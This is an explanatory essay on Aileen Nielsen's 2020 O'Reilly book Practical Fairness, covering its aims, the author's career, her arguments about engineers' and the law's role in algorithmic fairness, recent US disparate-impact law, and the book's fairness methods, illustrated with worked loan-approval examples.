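# Aileen Nielsen's Practical Fairness: argument, aims and reception

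## The book, its author and its intended readers

*Practical Fairness: Achieving Fair and Secure Data Models*, by Aileen Nielsen, is a 343-page manual for people who build machine-learning systems. O'Reilly Media, a technical publisher, released it in December 2020. Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns a task from examples. By 2020, businesses and governments were using such programs to help decide who got a loan, a job interview or bail. Nielsen, a data scientist and lawyer, thinks that the people who build these programs already decide who gets what, so fairness is part of their job, and that the law has to support them. Most of the book explains how to do that job, with example code.

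### How a trained model can discriminate

*Practical Fairness*, getAbstract's short summary of the book, describes machine learning as "teaching a computer program what correct output looks like". For example, a bank that wants to automate its loan decisions gathers its old applications, each with the applicant's income, debts and address, and the loan officer's decision. To train the model, a program tries many settings of a formula and keeps the ones whose output comes closest to the officers' decisions. The formula with those settings is the trained model. For a new application it returns a score, say 0.56, which the bank can read as a 56% chance that its officers would have approved the loan.

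The word "correct" is misleading, because the model is trained to match the officers' decisions and nobody checked whether they were right. If the officers treated some people worse than others, a model that matches them well will tend to do the same.

Leaving race or sex out of the data does not solve this. Suppose 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B have identical finances, but the officers approved 60% of A and only 40% of B. The bank deletes the column that records the group. The city has two districts, and 800 of the B applicants and 200 of the A applicants live in the north, while the rest live in the south. So the officers approved 440 of the 1,000 northerners (320 from B and 120 from A) and 560 of the 1,000 southerners. Since everyone's finances are the same, only the address is left to predict a decision, and a well-fitted model gives every northerner 0.44 and every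 southerner 0.56. If the bank now approves everyone who scores above 0.5, it approves the whole south and nobody in the north. The gap between the groups grows from 20 percentage points to 60, with 80% of A and 20% of B approved, even though the model had no data on anyone's group.

How the bank uses a score can matter more than the score itself. If the bank had treated the scores as odds in a lottery, the gap would have shrunk to about 7 points with the same model.

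A model can also be unfair for reasons other than biased past decisions. If a group makes up 2% of the examples, a formula can fit the data well overall and still be wrong about that group much of the time. The bank could train on whether people repaid, which sounds more objective than what officers thought, but it only has repayment records for people it approved.

A *protected group* is a set of people who share a trait, such as race or sex, on which the law forbids discrimination. Banks may turn down people with heavy debts, who are not a protected group. If A and B were racial groups, the bank in the example could be in serious legal trouble.

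The *data pipeline* is the series of steps from choosing the data, through training the model, to using it. The bank went wrong at the start, when it chose the officers' decisions as what the model should imitate, and again near the end, when it set a cut-off at 0.5. An engineer who inspected only the training step would have found the model working as intended. This is a good reason to organise a book on fairness around the pipeline, as Nielsen does.

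The arithmetic above shows that a model can easily end up behaving like the bank's without any ill will from its builder, but not how often deployed models do. According to O'Reilly's catalogue entry for Nielsen's book, systems used by companies and public bodies are repeating biases that people are working to eliminate elsewhere. The entry is a blurb, and it mentions "mounting evidence" without naming any.

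### Why Nielsen wrote it, and the limits she set

Nielsen explains why she wrote the book in its preface, which is free to read on O'Reilly's *Practical Fairness* page. She writes that data scientists and machine-learning engineers increasingly see that their work raises questions of fairness, but "are not adequately empowered to do anything about their concerns". Academic work on mathematical approaches to fairness was flourishing, and researchers and technology companies were giving away plenty of software. But she found that beginners lacked an introduction to the subject, and that most industries had no settled practice for even the most basic concerns.

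The blurb is more optimistic on that last point: "many realistic best practices are emerging at all steps along the data pipeline". Both statements can be true if the practices were emerging in papers and software packages but had not yet reached most workplaces. Nielsen set out to fill that gap.

She names three things that a reader should be able to do after finishing the book:

- spot potential fairness problems in the workflow and data practices of their own organisation
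- break a fairness concern down into distinct kinds of problem, and find the research that deals with each
- explain possible problems and solutions to colleagues who are not technical

The list is slightly odd for a book full of Python, since none of the three is "write fairer code", although the blurb promises that skill. Nielsen writes in the preface that the aim is "far more to help you get conceptually organized" than to teach particular packages, and that the ones she picked are not necessarily the best. Putting concepts first was prudent, since software interfaces go out of date much faster. She calls her selection of packages a snapshot and expects the toolbox to keep growing.

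The selection is also deliberately narrow. All the examples are in Python, because so much of the open-source work on fairness was in that language, and Nielsen regrets having to ignore good work in Java, R and MATLAB. Among Python packages, she favoured those with a broad range of tools and an organisation behind them over code that one or a few people maintained. She admits that this left out some "very interesting and high-quality work". It is probably the right choice for a beginner at a company, because a package that one doctoral student maintains may stop working when the student graduates, but it tilts the book towards what large sponsors chose to build. Some of the interfaces were so wordy that she shortened the code in the text and put the full examples in an online repository.

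Nielsen grants that fairness comes with "a political or ideological flavor" and says she has tried to keep politics and ideology out of the book. Because it is a practical manual rather than an academic treatise, she takes many notions for granted or defines them only as far as a practitioner needs in order to act. She writes that anything controversial in it is unintentional and that readers who want combative debates can find them elsewhere. She says she is targeting "cases of obvious injustice", and she starts from premises she expects everyone to share: people should have equal opportunities and fair treatment, digital products should not undermine autonomy or privacy, and relying on algorithms should make outcomes better and more secure.

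This is a sensible way to get a working engineer started. Someone who finds that a hiring model rejects nearly every woman does not need a theory of justice before looking into it. But the restriction to obvious cases does less to avoid controversy than Nielsen hopes, because people who agree that everyone deserves equal opportunity still disagree about what it requires. In the bank example, one reader will want the two groups approved at equal rates, and another will want the bank to ignore group membership and accept whatever rates result. Both can appeal to her premises. An engineer who then chooses a measure of fairness takes a side in this disagreement, whether or not they notice.

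Nielsen was also open about her own commitments. She pledged half of her royalties to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns and litigates for civil rights in the United States, and half to Mercy for Animals, a charity that opposes cruelty in the food industry. Her pledge to the ACLU follows from her view that unfair technology needs "legal, economic, and social solutions as well as technical ones". Her pledge to Mercy for Animals reflects a wish to extend the idea of fairness to animals and the Earth. She adds that the ACLU had no part in the book and has not reviewed or endorsed it.

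### Nielsen's career

Nielsen studied anthropology, law and physics, an unusual combination. She earned a bachelor's degree at Princeton in 2005, a master's at the University of Chicago in 2008, a law degree at Yale in 2011 and another master's at Columbia in 2014, according to Harvard Law School's *2025-2026 Visiting Faculty Appointments* (2025). Her Princeton degree was in anthropology and her Columbia degree was in physics, according to the speaker biography on the *Aileen Nielsen* page of PyCon, a conference for Python programmers.

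Nielsen worked in corporate law and in physics laboratories before she turned to data. She was a data scientist on Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign and then an engineer at One Drop, a mobile health company, where she worked on products for managing diabetes. According to her PyCon biography, her start-up work was aimed at "under-served populations", especially groups that had gained little from mobile technology. So she was interested in whom technology leaves out some years before the book, which has a section on products that work better for privileged people.

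By 2018 Nielsen was at another young New York company, working with neural networks and time series, which are measurements ordered in time. Her first book, *Practical Time Series Analysis* (2019), was also about time series. Her biography for a New York data conference, on O'Reilly's *Aileen Nielsen* page, listed *Practical Fairness* as due in the summer of 2020. The book came out some months later, after what she calls the complications of writing during the coronavirus pandemic.

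Alongside her engineering work, Nielsen chaired the New York City Bar Association's Science and Law committee until 2020, according to RegHorizon's *Aileen Nielsen* profile. The committee's members consider how to regulate new developments in science and computing and what those developments mean for legal practice, according to PyData's *Aileen Nielsen* page.

Aileen Nielsen was a fellow in law and technology at ETH Zurich's Center for Law and Economics when she wrote *Practical Fairness*. She taught a course there called Law and Tech, and in the preface she thanks its students for their questions about her lectures on AI fairness. She had already tried out some of the book's material on people new to it.

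She has since moved further towards law. Harvard Law School's *Aileen Nielsen* page lists her as a Visiting Assistant Professor for 2025–2026, when she was still a doctoral candidate at ETH Zurich. Her courses that year included torts (the law of civil wrongs), privacy law, and a seminar on law and human attention. It is unclear where she has worked since that academic year ended. Her recent articles are legal and experimental, and include "AI's Categorical Fairness" (2025) and an experiment on whether people feel that an AI system itself can invade their privacy.

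### Structure and readership

The book has twelve chapters. The first two cover what fairness means in technology and how to measure it, and the third covers choosing data. Chapters 4 to 6 explain how to make results fairer by changing the data before training (pre-processing), the training itself (in-processing) or the model's outputs (post-processing). Chapter 7 is about auditing a finished model, and chapter 8 is about explaining its outputs. Privacy and security get a chapter each, because Nielsen counts them as parts of fairness alongside equity, and the last two chapters cover product design and the law. This account of the book is based on published summaries and on the preface, contents list and openings of most chapters, which O'Reilly lets anyone read.

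The contents list also shows the book's age, because chatbots appear in it only once, in a heading near the end of the law chapter. Nielsen mostly had in mind models like the bank's in the example above, which take a row of facts about a person and return a score or a yes or no.

Nielsen, O'Reilly and getAbstract differ on who should read *Practical Fairness*. Nielsen promises "an accessible overview for beginners in this field", but O'Reilly's catalogue labels the book "Intermediate to advanced" and the editors at getAbstract mark it "For Experts".

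Nielsen uses "this field" to mean fairness. She addresses "practicing data scientists and technologists", who can already load a data set, train a model in Python and judge whether it predicts well, but may never have checked whether it predicts equally well for women and men. The book's contents list fits this reading. No chapter teaches Python or the basics of machine learning, while six of the twelve have sections headed "Code Demonstration", mostly paired with one on how the method works. O'Reilly seems to have graded the skills readers need before they start, while Nielsen was describing what they don't yet know. The company getAbstract sells summaries to a broad business audience, and compared with that audience, anyone who trains models for a living probably counts as an expert.

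That leaves out many people with a stake in the subject. Judging by the headings, managers and lawyers could follow the opening chapter and the last two but would have to skip much of the middle. Nielsen's third aim suggests that she expected to reach them through data scientist colleagues who had read the book.

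## Why Nielsen holds engineers and product teams responsible

### Decisions that nobody discusses

Nielsen's first chapter begins with three questions that she thinks every society has to answer: who gets what, how we decide who gets what, and who decides who decides. She calls the answers rules of allocation, rules of decision and rules of political authority. She argues that societies now answer these questions partly through algorithms. Software engineers and user-experience designers don't usually raise such questions in team meetings, but "they make such determinations every day in their work".

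For example, someone at the bank that trained a model on its loan officers' old decisions had to choose how to turn the model's scores into approvals, and that choice determined who got a loan. Many machine-learning libraries count a score above 0.5 as a yes unless the programmer changes the setting. An engineer could therefore have given loans to the whole south of the city and to nobody in the north just by leaving the default alone, which no one would have put on a meeting's agenda.

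On this view, engineers already make choices that affect fairness, and Nielsen wants them to notice. But causing an outcome is not enough to make them responsible for it, since an engineer who builds what a manager specified can reasonably say that the manager decided. Her argument is strongest for choices too small for a manager to see, like the default cut-off, and weaker for the decision to automate lending at all, which the engineer could only have refused to carry out.

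According to getAbstract, Nielsen also considers it unfair for a technology to break a community's norms, which often happens once a great many people use it. The summary mentions drones and bots aimed at dating apps. One drone over a park bothers hardly anyone, but ten thousand would be a nuisance, and the company that plans to sell that many is in the best position to foresee the problem.

### Her replies to sceptics

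Chapter 1 has a section for sceptical readers. According to O'Reilly's contents list, it covers whether fairness will slow innovation and whether neglecting fairness has any real consequences. In getAbstract's summary, Nielsen replies that a demand for fairness can stimulate new ideas in mathematics, computer science and law, and that companies that ignore it risk legal trouble and a consumer backlash.

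Nielsen's reply about innovation is true of research, and much of *Practical Fairness* teaches techniques that researchers invented because they were worried about fairness. But a founder who complains about innovation is usually worried about launching late, which new mathematics won't prevent.

*Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, an article by technical, policy and legal experts, disputes the common belief that engineers have to give up accuracy to make a biased model fairer. An admiring reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal in which legal scholars recommend each other's work, grants that the trade-off may exist for a model that is already as accurate as possible, but thinks that such models exist only in theory. A team with an ordinary model may therefore be able to find another that is about as accurate and treats groups more evenly, if it looks for one.

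The threat of legal trouble and backlash matters only to the extent that courts and customers actually punish unfairness. Nielsen makes clear in her last chapter that she doubts customers do.

### From the model to the product

In chapter 11 Nielsen turns from models to the products that companies build on them, such as a game, a report that managers use to allocate resources, or software that salespeople sell to small government offices. She wants the people who write the code to think about which products it makes possible. A small government office probably employs nobody who could check the software, so if the vendor's engineers didn't check it, probably no one will.

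Nielsen cites staff protests at Google and Amazon over government contracts, in areas such as immigration control and warfare, as evidence that engineers feel responsible for the effects of their work. She judges that the protests succeeded at Google and were less successful at Amazon. Conscientious employees can still lose because they don't sign the contracts. This is a good reason for her next demand, that the people in charge of a product also develop a sense of responsibility, with guidelines they can act on.

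The chapter's headings name more specific duties. The explanations here give the usual meaning of each term, which may differ from Nielsen's own treatment:

- Reasonable expectations: a product should do what its users would sensibly assume it does, and the company should tell them when that changes.
- Fiduciary obligations: a lawyer must put a client's interests first, and some scholars want companies that hold people's data to owe them similar loyalty.
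- Record keeping: a team should write down which data and settings it used, so that someone can trace a fault years later.
- Products that work better for privileged people: speech recognition, for example, may understand a newsreader better than a recent immigrant.
- Dark patterns: these are designs that steer people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, such as a subscription that takes one click to start and a phone call to cancel.

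Other headings cover checking what customers do with a product and tracking its downstream users, which is much more than most software companies do after a sale.

Several of these duties protect the user, who is often not the person at risk. The bank is the user of its lending model, which may serve the bank's interests and meet all its expectations while rejecting every applicant from the north of the city. Those applicants never chose the product and can't stop using it.

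### Why she turns to law

Nielsen opens chapter 12 with the deliberately provocative claim that law is "the ultimate arbiter of what matters" for fairness in machine learning. She thinks this is good because competition and reputation won't solve the problem by themselves.

Nielsen gives four reasons. People buy on price and other economic grounds, whatever their values. Even if they wanted to buy fair products, they would lack the information and training to recognise them. The people an unfair product hurts most may have little influence in its market. And digital products shape markets and culture as much as markets and culture shape them, so consumer demand is not an independent check on what companies make.

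Nielsen illustrates her first reason with the privacy paradox. People say they care deeply about privacy, but in experiments they generally won't pay even small amounts for it. They may care less than they say, or they may not know what the payment would buy because they can't tell what an app does with their data, which is Nielsen's second reason. Either way, the more private product earns its maker little, so it hardly matters to her argument which explanation is right.

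The third reason seems the most important for models that make decisions about people. Employers buy hiring software and banks buy lending models. The applicants aren't the customers, so they can't refuse to buy these products.

More recent work on privacy supports her distrust of markets. Stucke (2025), in *AI, Antitrust & Privacy*, argues that when companies profit from surveillance and manipulation, more competition can make matters worse, because a company that holds back loses business to those that don't.

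This undercuts her warning to sceptics about a consumer backlash. If people rarely buy on grounds of fairness, a company can expect to treat people unfairly without losing many customers. Public anger does sometimes hurt a company, but usually after a scandal, which requires someone to discover the unfairness. Legal trouble is therefore the main threat, so her case to a company that cares only about profit depends heavily on what the law requires and who enforces it.

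### What is left for the engineer to decide

If law is the ultimate arbiter, engineers might conclude that their only duty is to comply with it. That conclusion would conflict with Nielsen's view that they should take responsibility.

The two claims are easier to reconcile if they answer different questions from chapter 1. Engineers help settle who gets what and how, while law settles who decides who decides and can overrule the engineers. Law also tends to intervene late. By the time a court hears a case about a lending model, the model may have rejected thousands of applicants based on choices its builders made.

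Besides, there is often no legal instruction to follow. Bambauer and Zarsky, in *Fair-Enough AI* (2025), point out that an AI system can be disproportionate, exploitable or opaque, and can be inaccurate or biased in several ways. They complain that governance frameworks and ethical guidelines lack concrete standards and offer little help in choosing between competing versions of fairness. If legislators and managers don't make that choice, the engineer has to.

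The phrase "what matters" raises a harder problem. Law may settle what a company must do, but if it also determined what matters for fairness, a change in government policy could make an unfair model fair without anyone touching the code. Nielsen's appeal to "obvious injustice" in the preface suggests that she wouldn't accept this, since an injustice that is obvious to everyone doesn't depend on a statute.

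Sonia Katyal, a law professor, warned in 2019 that people who look only to the state for algorithmic accountability are looking in the wrong place. Events in the United States since 2025 suggest she was right.

### Disparate impact in 2025 and 2026

The American legal doctrine that best fits unfair algorithms is *disparate impact*, under which a practice that looks neutral can be unlawful because it burdens a protected group more than others. *When Machines Discriminate*, Bains's report for the civil rights coalition The Leadership Conference, explains that such a practice is unlawful unless it serves a substantial and important interest and could not be designed to discriminate less. Nobody has to prove that anyone meant to discriminate, which matters a great deal when a program made the decision.

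Suppose groups A and B in the bank example are racial groups. The bank approved 80% of A and 20% of B. It might defend the model by saying it needs to predict who is a good risk. But all the applicants had identical finances, and a model without the address would have given everyone the same score. That model would be less discriminatory, and the bank would struggle to explain why it didn't use it.

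The Supreme Court brought the doctrine of disparate impact into employment law in 1971, in a case about a power company that required workers to have a high-school diploma and pass standardised tests. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible", reconsider pending cases that relied on it, and explore whether federal law could override state versions.

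In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed the disparate impact part of its rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans racial discrimination by bodies that receive federal money. According to Bains, it did so without taking public comment. The repeal had a large effect because the Supreme Court had ruled in 2001 that individuals can't bring disparate impact claims under Title VI, so only government agencies could enforce the disparate impact rules.

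A president can't repeal a statute by order, though, and much of the doctrine is still in place. *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* (Banks, Charles and colleagues, September 2026) describes how the doctrine stands under each of the main civil rights laws. The Justice Department's position on lending and employment comes from June 2026 opinions by its Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch.

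| US law | Covers | Disparate impact in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII of the Civil Rights Act | Employment | Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991. The Justice Department now considers the federal guidance on it unconstitutional. |
| Fair Housing Act | Housing | The Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the act allows such claims. |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Lending | The Justice Department now says that the act creates no such liability. |
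| Title VI of the Civil Rights Act | Bodies that receive federal money | Individuals can't sue, and the Justice Department has repealed its own rule. |

These opinions don't bind the courts. A rejected borrower could still sue the bank and argue that the department has misread the law, but could not count on federal help.

Private lawsuits also continue. Banks and colleagues cite *Mobley v. Workday*, a suit against a company that sells software for screening job applicants. Nielsen had this kind of downstream responsibility in mind in chapter 11.

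States have made mixed progress with their own laws. Farahany, a law professor who teaches AI governance through a newsletter, wrote in autumn 2025 that California's new rules on AI bias would start that October, while Colorado had postponed a broader law on AI discrimination. In December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to argue that existing federal law overrides state laws on AI. Bains calls the legal theories behind that order far-fetched and expects states and private parties to continue enforcing disparate impact rules.

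Banks and colleagues are gloomier, mainly because of the Supreme Court. In *Louisiana v. Callais*, decided in April 2026, the Court narrowed a part of the Voting Rights Act that Congress had written to cover discriminatory results as well as intent. The ruling concerned electoral districts and did not change employment or housing law. But Banks and colleagues fear the Court will extend its reasoning, which treats almost any attention to race as suspect, even when the aim is to reduce inequality.

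If so, an engineer could get into trouble for fixing a model. Banks and colleagues imagine an employer that finds its screening model selects white applicants at a much higher rate than Black applicants. The employer retrains the model on reweighted data, a method from Nielsen's chapter 4, or switches to a model with a smaller gap. A court could treat either step as racial discrimination. The precedent is a 2009 Supreme Court ruling against New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better.

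If courts went that far, a company that never compared its results by race would be safer than one that looked and tried to help. They may not. New Haven discarded exam results after people had spent months studying, whereas an engineer can adjust a model before anyone applies. Banks and colleagues also cite the legal scholar Pauline Kim, who argues that correcting a model in this way doesn't classify anyone by race.

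The European Union has kept its protections. Since 2000, EU directives have banned indirect discrimination, a concept similar to disparate impact. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which appears twice in the headings of Nielsen's law chapter, still applies, and the EU added an AI Act in 2024, with duties that take effect in stages. A hiring model that produces a gap between groups can therefore still create legal problems in the EU, even though the US government no longer wants to pursue such gaps.

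Nielsen was right that law strongly influences what companies do about fairness. Whether this is "a good thing" depends on the law, and in 2020 it was easier to assume that American law would keep pushing companies in the direction she favored. The headings in her law chapter are mostly about privacy, security, explanations and particular technologies such as facial recognition, and none mentions disparate impact or any civil rights statute.

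### Nielsen's own legal proposals

In 2020, Nielsen proposed in *Accuracy Bounding* that regulators limit how accurate algorithmic products may be. Companies compete to make their models more accurate, and she thinks they neglect other qualities as a result. If no product could exceed a set level of accuracy, companies would have to compete on other qualities, such as fairness, robustness or transparency. She hoped the limit would reduce bias, surveillance and economic disruption while lawyers and engineers worked out shared definitions of quality.

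The proposal is simple, since a regulator could state the limit as a number and adjust it. But chapter 12 of Nielsen's own book gives a reason to doubt that it would work. If buyers don't choose products for their fairness and couldn't judge it anyway, companies that can no longer compete on accuracy may compete on price instead of fairness.

A cap also doesn't determine who the errors harm. A model that is right about 900 people in 1,000 meets a 90% accuracy limit whether its 100 mistakes are spread evenly across the population or all affect one small minority.

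Nielsen worries about too much accuracy, whereas the EU's AI Act addresses too little by requiring an "appropriate level of accuracy" from high-risk systems. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) show that even this apparently technical requirement involves value judgements, because someone has to decide how to define and measure accuracy in each context. A regulator who wanted to cap accuracy would have to make the same decisions.

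Still, her worry remains relevant. Banks and colleagues note that when groups actually differ in the outcome a model predicts, for instance because past discrimination left one group poorer, a more accurate model can produce larger gaps between them. In the civil rights era, removing an unfair barrier often made decisions both fairer and more accurate, but with AI, making decisions more accurate may not make them fairer.

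Nielsen returned to the subject in "Too Accurate A.I.", one of two related articles that Harvard Law School lists for 2025. She argues that excessive accuracy could soon do serious harm to individuals and widespread harm to society, but allows that accurate AI might be part of the solution. This position is more qualified than a general cap on accuracy. The other article, "AI's Categorical Fairness", appeared in the *American Journal of Law and Equality*.

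Her work on privacy lawsuits bears more directly on who is responsible for what a program does. In *Algorithms and the Privacy Torts*, Nielsen (2025) surveyed recent American cases and found that courts generally accept that an algorithm's conduct can amount to a privacy violation. They are more sceptical of claims that someone exposed private information only to an algorithm. Using an algorithm does not in itself make the conduct more or less offensive. A company therefore can't expect to escape liability by blaming its software.

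These rulings come from individual lawsuits and need no new statute or federal agency willing to act. For someone who relies on law to support conscientious engineers, they may be more reliable than federal civil rights enforcement has proved, although they protect privacy better than they protect equal treatment.

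## The methods the book teaches

### Targets and metrics

In chapter 2, Nielsen asks engineers what they are aiming for in equity, privacy and security. They could set numerical quotas, or leave the targets deliberately vague so that they keep trying to do better. She then introduces fairness metrics, numbers used to compare how a model treats different groups or individuals. She warns that people get what they measure and that "no single metric can fully encompass or guarantee fairness".

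A little arithmetic shows why. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, define three common metrics for equity, which for a bank come to this:

- Demographic parity: the model approves the same share of each group.
- Equality of opportunity: the model approves the same share of the qualified members of each group.
- Equality of odds: the model does that and also approves the same share of the unqualified members of each group.

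In an invented example, group A has 50 applicants, of whom 40 are qualified, and group B has 50, of whom 20 are qualified. A model approves 80% of the qualified applicants in each group and nobody else, which means 32 people from A and 16 from B. The model satisfies equality of opportunity and equality of odds, but it fails demographic parity because it approves 64% of A and only 32% of B.

The bank could raise B's rate to 64% by also approving 16 of B's 30 unqualified applicants. It would then fail equality of odds, because it approves no unqualified applicants from A. To satisfy all three metrics with these numbers, the model would have to approve qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, as it could by approving people at random.

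The bank could also reach demographic parity by rejecting half the people it had approved from A, which would help nobody in B. Engineers call this levelling down. Oracle changed its fairness software in April 2024 to avoid it, according to the company's *Release Notes*.

Which metric to use depends largely on whether the engineer trusts the label "qualified", a judgment that no software package can make. An engineer who trusts the label will probably prefer equality of opportunity, while one who thinks past discrimination shaped it has a reason to prefer demographic parity.

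### Two tests for data

In Chapter 3, on choosing data, Nielsen raises two concerns about any data set. *Fidelity* is whether the data is accurate. Her example is a college that builds an admissions algorithm on records in which students' names and grades have got mixed up. *Provenance* is whether the data was obtained fairly. She imagines a psychiatrist who sells the names of depressed patients to a marketing agency. The list may be accurate, but a data scientist at the agency shouldn't use it.

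Nielsen points out that most businesses care about fidelity anyway, since inaccurate data makes their products worse. They have much less commercial reason to ask about provenance, and the agency may make more money if nobody asks.

The loan officers' old decisions are harder to judge. The bank obtained them legitimately, and they pass the fidelity test if it wants a record of what the officers did, but they may fail if it wants a record of who deserved a loan. Chapter 3's case study on matching data sets to questions is probably the most useful part of the book for catching the bank's mistake of confusing the two.

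### Reweighting the data

Chapter 4 covers pre-processing, and Nielsen sees several advantages in starting with the data. If a team removes discrimination from the data, a careless colleague further down the pipeline can do less damage. Some of these methods are also easier to inspect than changes to the training. And the team can measure its progress on both the data and the model's outputs.

The simplest method is to delete the column that records the protected trait, which didn't help the bank. Another is to relabel some of the past decisions to make the data fairer, but this falsifies the record. Reweighting leaves the records unchanged and makes some count more than others during training. Nielsen uses IBM's open-source toolkit AI Fairness 360 (AIF360), which includes reweighting and credits it in the documentation to a 2012 paper by Kamiran and Calders.

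Each record gets a weight that depends on the person's group and on the label, which here is the officer's decision:

weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label)

The numerator is the share of records this combination would make up if group and decision were unrelated, and the denominator is the share it actually makes up. Combinations that are rarer than expected therefore get a weight above 1.

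In another invented example, groups A and B have 50 applicants each, and the officers approved 30 from A and 10 from B. Half of the applicants are in A and the officers approved 40% of everyone, so approved members of A should make up 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of the records. They make up 30%, so their weight is 0.2 / 0.3, or about 0.67.

| Applicants | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
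| A, approved | 30 | 0.67 | 20 |
| A, refused | 20 | 1.5 | 30 |
| B, approved | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| B, refused | 40 | 0.75 | 30 |

After weighting, each group has 20 approvals out of 50, or 40%. A model trained on the weighted records therefore learns from data in which group and approval are no longer linked.

Reweighting would have solved the problem at the bank with the northern and southern districts. With the right weights, the approval rate in its records is 50% in both districts, so an applicant's address no longer predicts approval and every applicant scores 0.5. The default cut-off then cannot separate the groups, which supports Nielsen's point about careless colleagues.

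That example suits the method unusually well, because the officers favoured A over B and had no separate prejudice against the north. If they had also marked down northerners within each group, the weights would not have removed that bias. The weights also equalise approval rates whether or not the groups are equally qualified. The bank has to know the group of every past applicant to calculate them.

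### Changing the training or the outputs

In *AI Fairness*, a short guide to AIF360, Mahoney, Varshney and Hind (2020) call pre-processing the best time to address bias, because most bias comes from the data. But they note that altering the data can raise legal issues, and that a team may not be able to alter it at all. They recommend in-processing, the subject of Nielsen's chapter 5, if the team can change how the model learns.

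One of that chapter's methods is adversarial debiasing, which comes from Zhang and colleagues. It trains a predictor, which estimates the outcome, alongside an adversary, which estimates each person's group from the predictor's output. Training rewards the predictor for its own accuracy and for the adversary's errors, so the predictor's output should reveal as little as possible about anyone's group.

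Zhang and colleagues tried this on census data, predicting people's income bracket. Their model came within 1% of equality of odds for women and men and lost little accuracy. They warn that it can be hard to get two competing models to converge, and their mathematical guarantees rest on assumptions that most neural networks don't meet.

They also ran a small artificial test. An ordinary model gave people extra points for belonging to one group. The debiased model took points away from the same people to cancel out another input that was correlated with the group. Its predictions no longer depended on the group overall, but it achieved this by explicitly scoring people on their membership, which would concern a bank's lawyers.

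Chapter 6 covers post-processing. The best-known method of this kind comes from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016). It uses the model's scores to pick a separate cut-off for each group, so that qualified people have the same chance of approval whichever group they belong to. This takes little computation because nobody has to retrain the model. But two applicants with the same score can get different answers because of their group, and the bank has to know each applicant's group when it decides.

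### Models that nobody can open

Nielsen expects many readers to need post-processing because an employer will hand them a finished model they can't look inside. Anyone who finds this unrealistic, she writes, has "likely not worked in the real world for long enough". Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that many American states use to predict whether someone will commit another crime. Its predictions can affect decisions about bail, sentence length and parole. If state governments accept a secret model for these decisions, a junior data scientist is unlikely to persuade a software vendor to reveal how its model works.

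In chapter 7, *Model Auditing for Fairness and Discrimination*, Nielsen asks readers to imagine that they are evaluating someone else's system. In a white-box audit they can read the code, though they may still not understand the model. In a black-box audit they can only run it. She thinks audits are necessary even when everyone means well, because people who work on a complex system can't anticipate everything it will do.

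One way to audit a black box is to use counterfactual inputs. The auditor runs the model on an applicant, changes one fact, runs it again and compares the results. If the auditor changes an applicant's location from the north of the city to the south, the bank's original model raises the score from 0.44 to 0.56, although the applicant's finances are the same.

An auditor who changed only the applicant's group would see no effect and clear the model. To catch the gap, the auditor has to compare approval rates between the groups or look for inputs that stand in for group membership. Chapter 7 has sections on this kind of indirect influence and on building a "model of the model", which usually means training a simple, readable model to imitate the closed one.

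### Why privacy and security count as fairness

Before Chapter 8, the book is mostly about differences between groups. That chapter, *Interpretable Models and Explainability Algorithms*, introduces arbitrary or opaque decisions as a kind of unfairness that can happen to anyone. Nielsen compares the remedy to due process in law, which gives people a right to a sound procedure and a reasonable decision. She adds that a system capable of arbitrary decisions puts everyone subject to it at risk, so she also sees this as a matter of security.

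This helps explain why privacy and security get their own chapters. In a membership attack, someone studies a model's outputs to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. If a hospital trained the model on patients with a certain disease, finding a person's record there reveals their diagnosis. Like the psychiatrist's patients, that person is harmed by data they gave for a different purpose.

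Nielsen accepts that organisations tend to settle for "good enough" privacy. Data that seems anonymous today may become identifiable when someone publishes another data set to compare it with. She prefers techniques that mathematically guarantee a degree of privacy, where they exist, because they offer some protection against future methods of identifying people.

Chapter 10, *ML Models and Security*, covers people who make a model behave in ways its builders did not anticipate. They can manipulate the input to a finished model (evasion) or tamper with the data it learns from (poisoning). In Nielsen's example, merely rotating photographs of skin lesions, which is legal, changed whether a model classified them as cancerous. She says the chapter is not a security checklist, and it leaves out ordinary cybersecurity.

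A definition of fairness this broad is easier to defend on practical grounds than on philosophical ones. A reader could object that it covers almost anything that can go wrong with a model and so stops being useful. But it includes both equity and privacy, which can conflict. Most of the methods in chapters 4 to 6 require data on people's race or sex, which a privacy officer would rather not collect. An engineer who learns about equity and privacy from separate books might not notice the conflict until late in a project.

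### What practitioners do with the tools

*Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2022) describes a study of eleven practitioners much like Nielsen's intended readers. They had encountered fairness problems at work but had never used a fairness toolkit. They built a model to decide which Portuguese school pupils needed extra tutoring, then thought aloud while trying AIF360 and Fairlearn, a similar toolkit that began at Microsoft.

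Nine of the eleven assumed that sex was a sensitive trait, and seven of those nine tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring such traits. None of those seven considered whether other columns might act as proxies for the traits. Seven of the eleven had set out to predict a number, such as a grade, but five of them switched to predicting categories because the toolkits handled those better. Most of the eleven copied code straight from the tutorials, and only one thought through what the choice of metric or sensitive trait implied.

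They had about half an hour with the toolkits, so this was a study of first impressions. Still, 14 of the 24 people who answered a related question in the accompanying survey said they would look for the fastest fix at work too. This is good evidence for Nielsen's decision to put concepts before software packages. It also suggests that some of her readers will skip to the code demonstrations and copy them.

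Breaking a fairness problem into its parts, one of Nielsen's three aims, seems to be hard even for people who know what the parts are. In *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023) gave 37 students with some training in machine learning a 45-minute lecture on how each stage of the pipeline can cause unfairness. The students then struggled to trace specific harms to plausible causes, and several teams just blamed "biased data". A whole book should do better than one lecture, but teaching the concepts may still not be enough.

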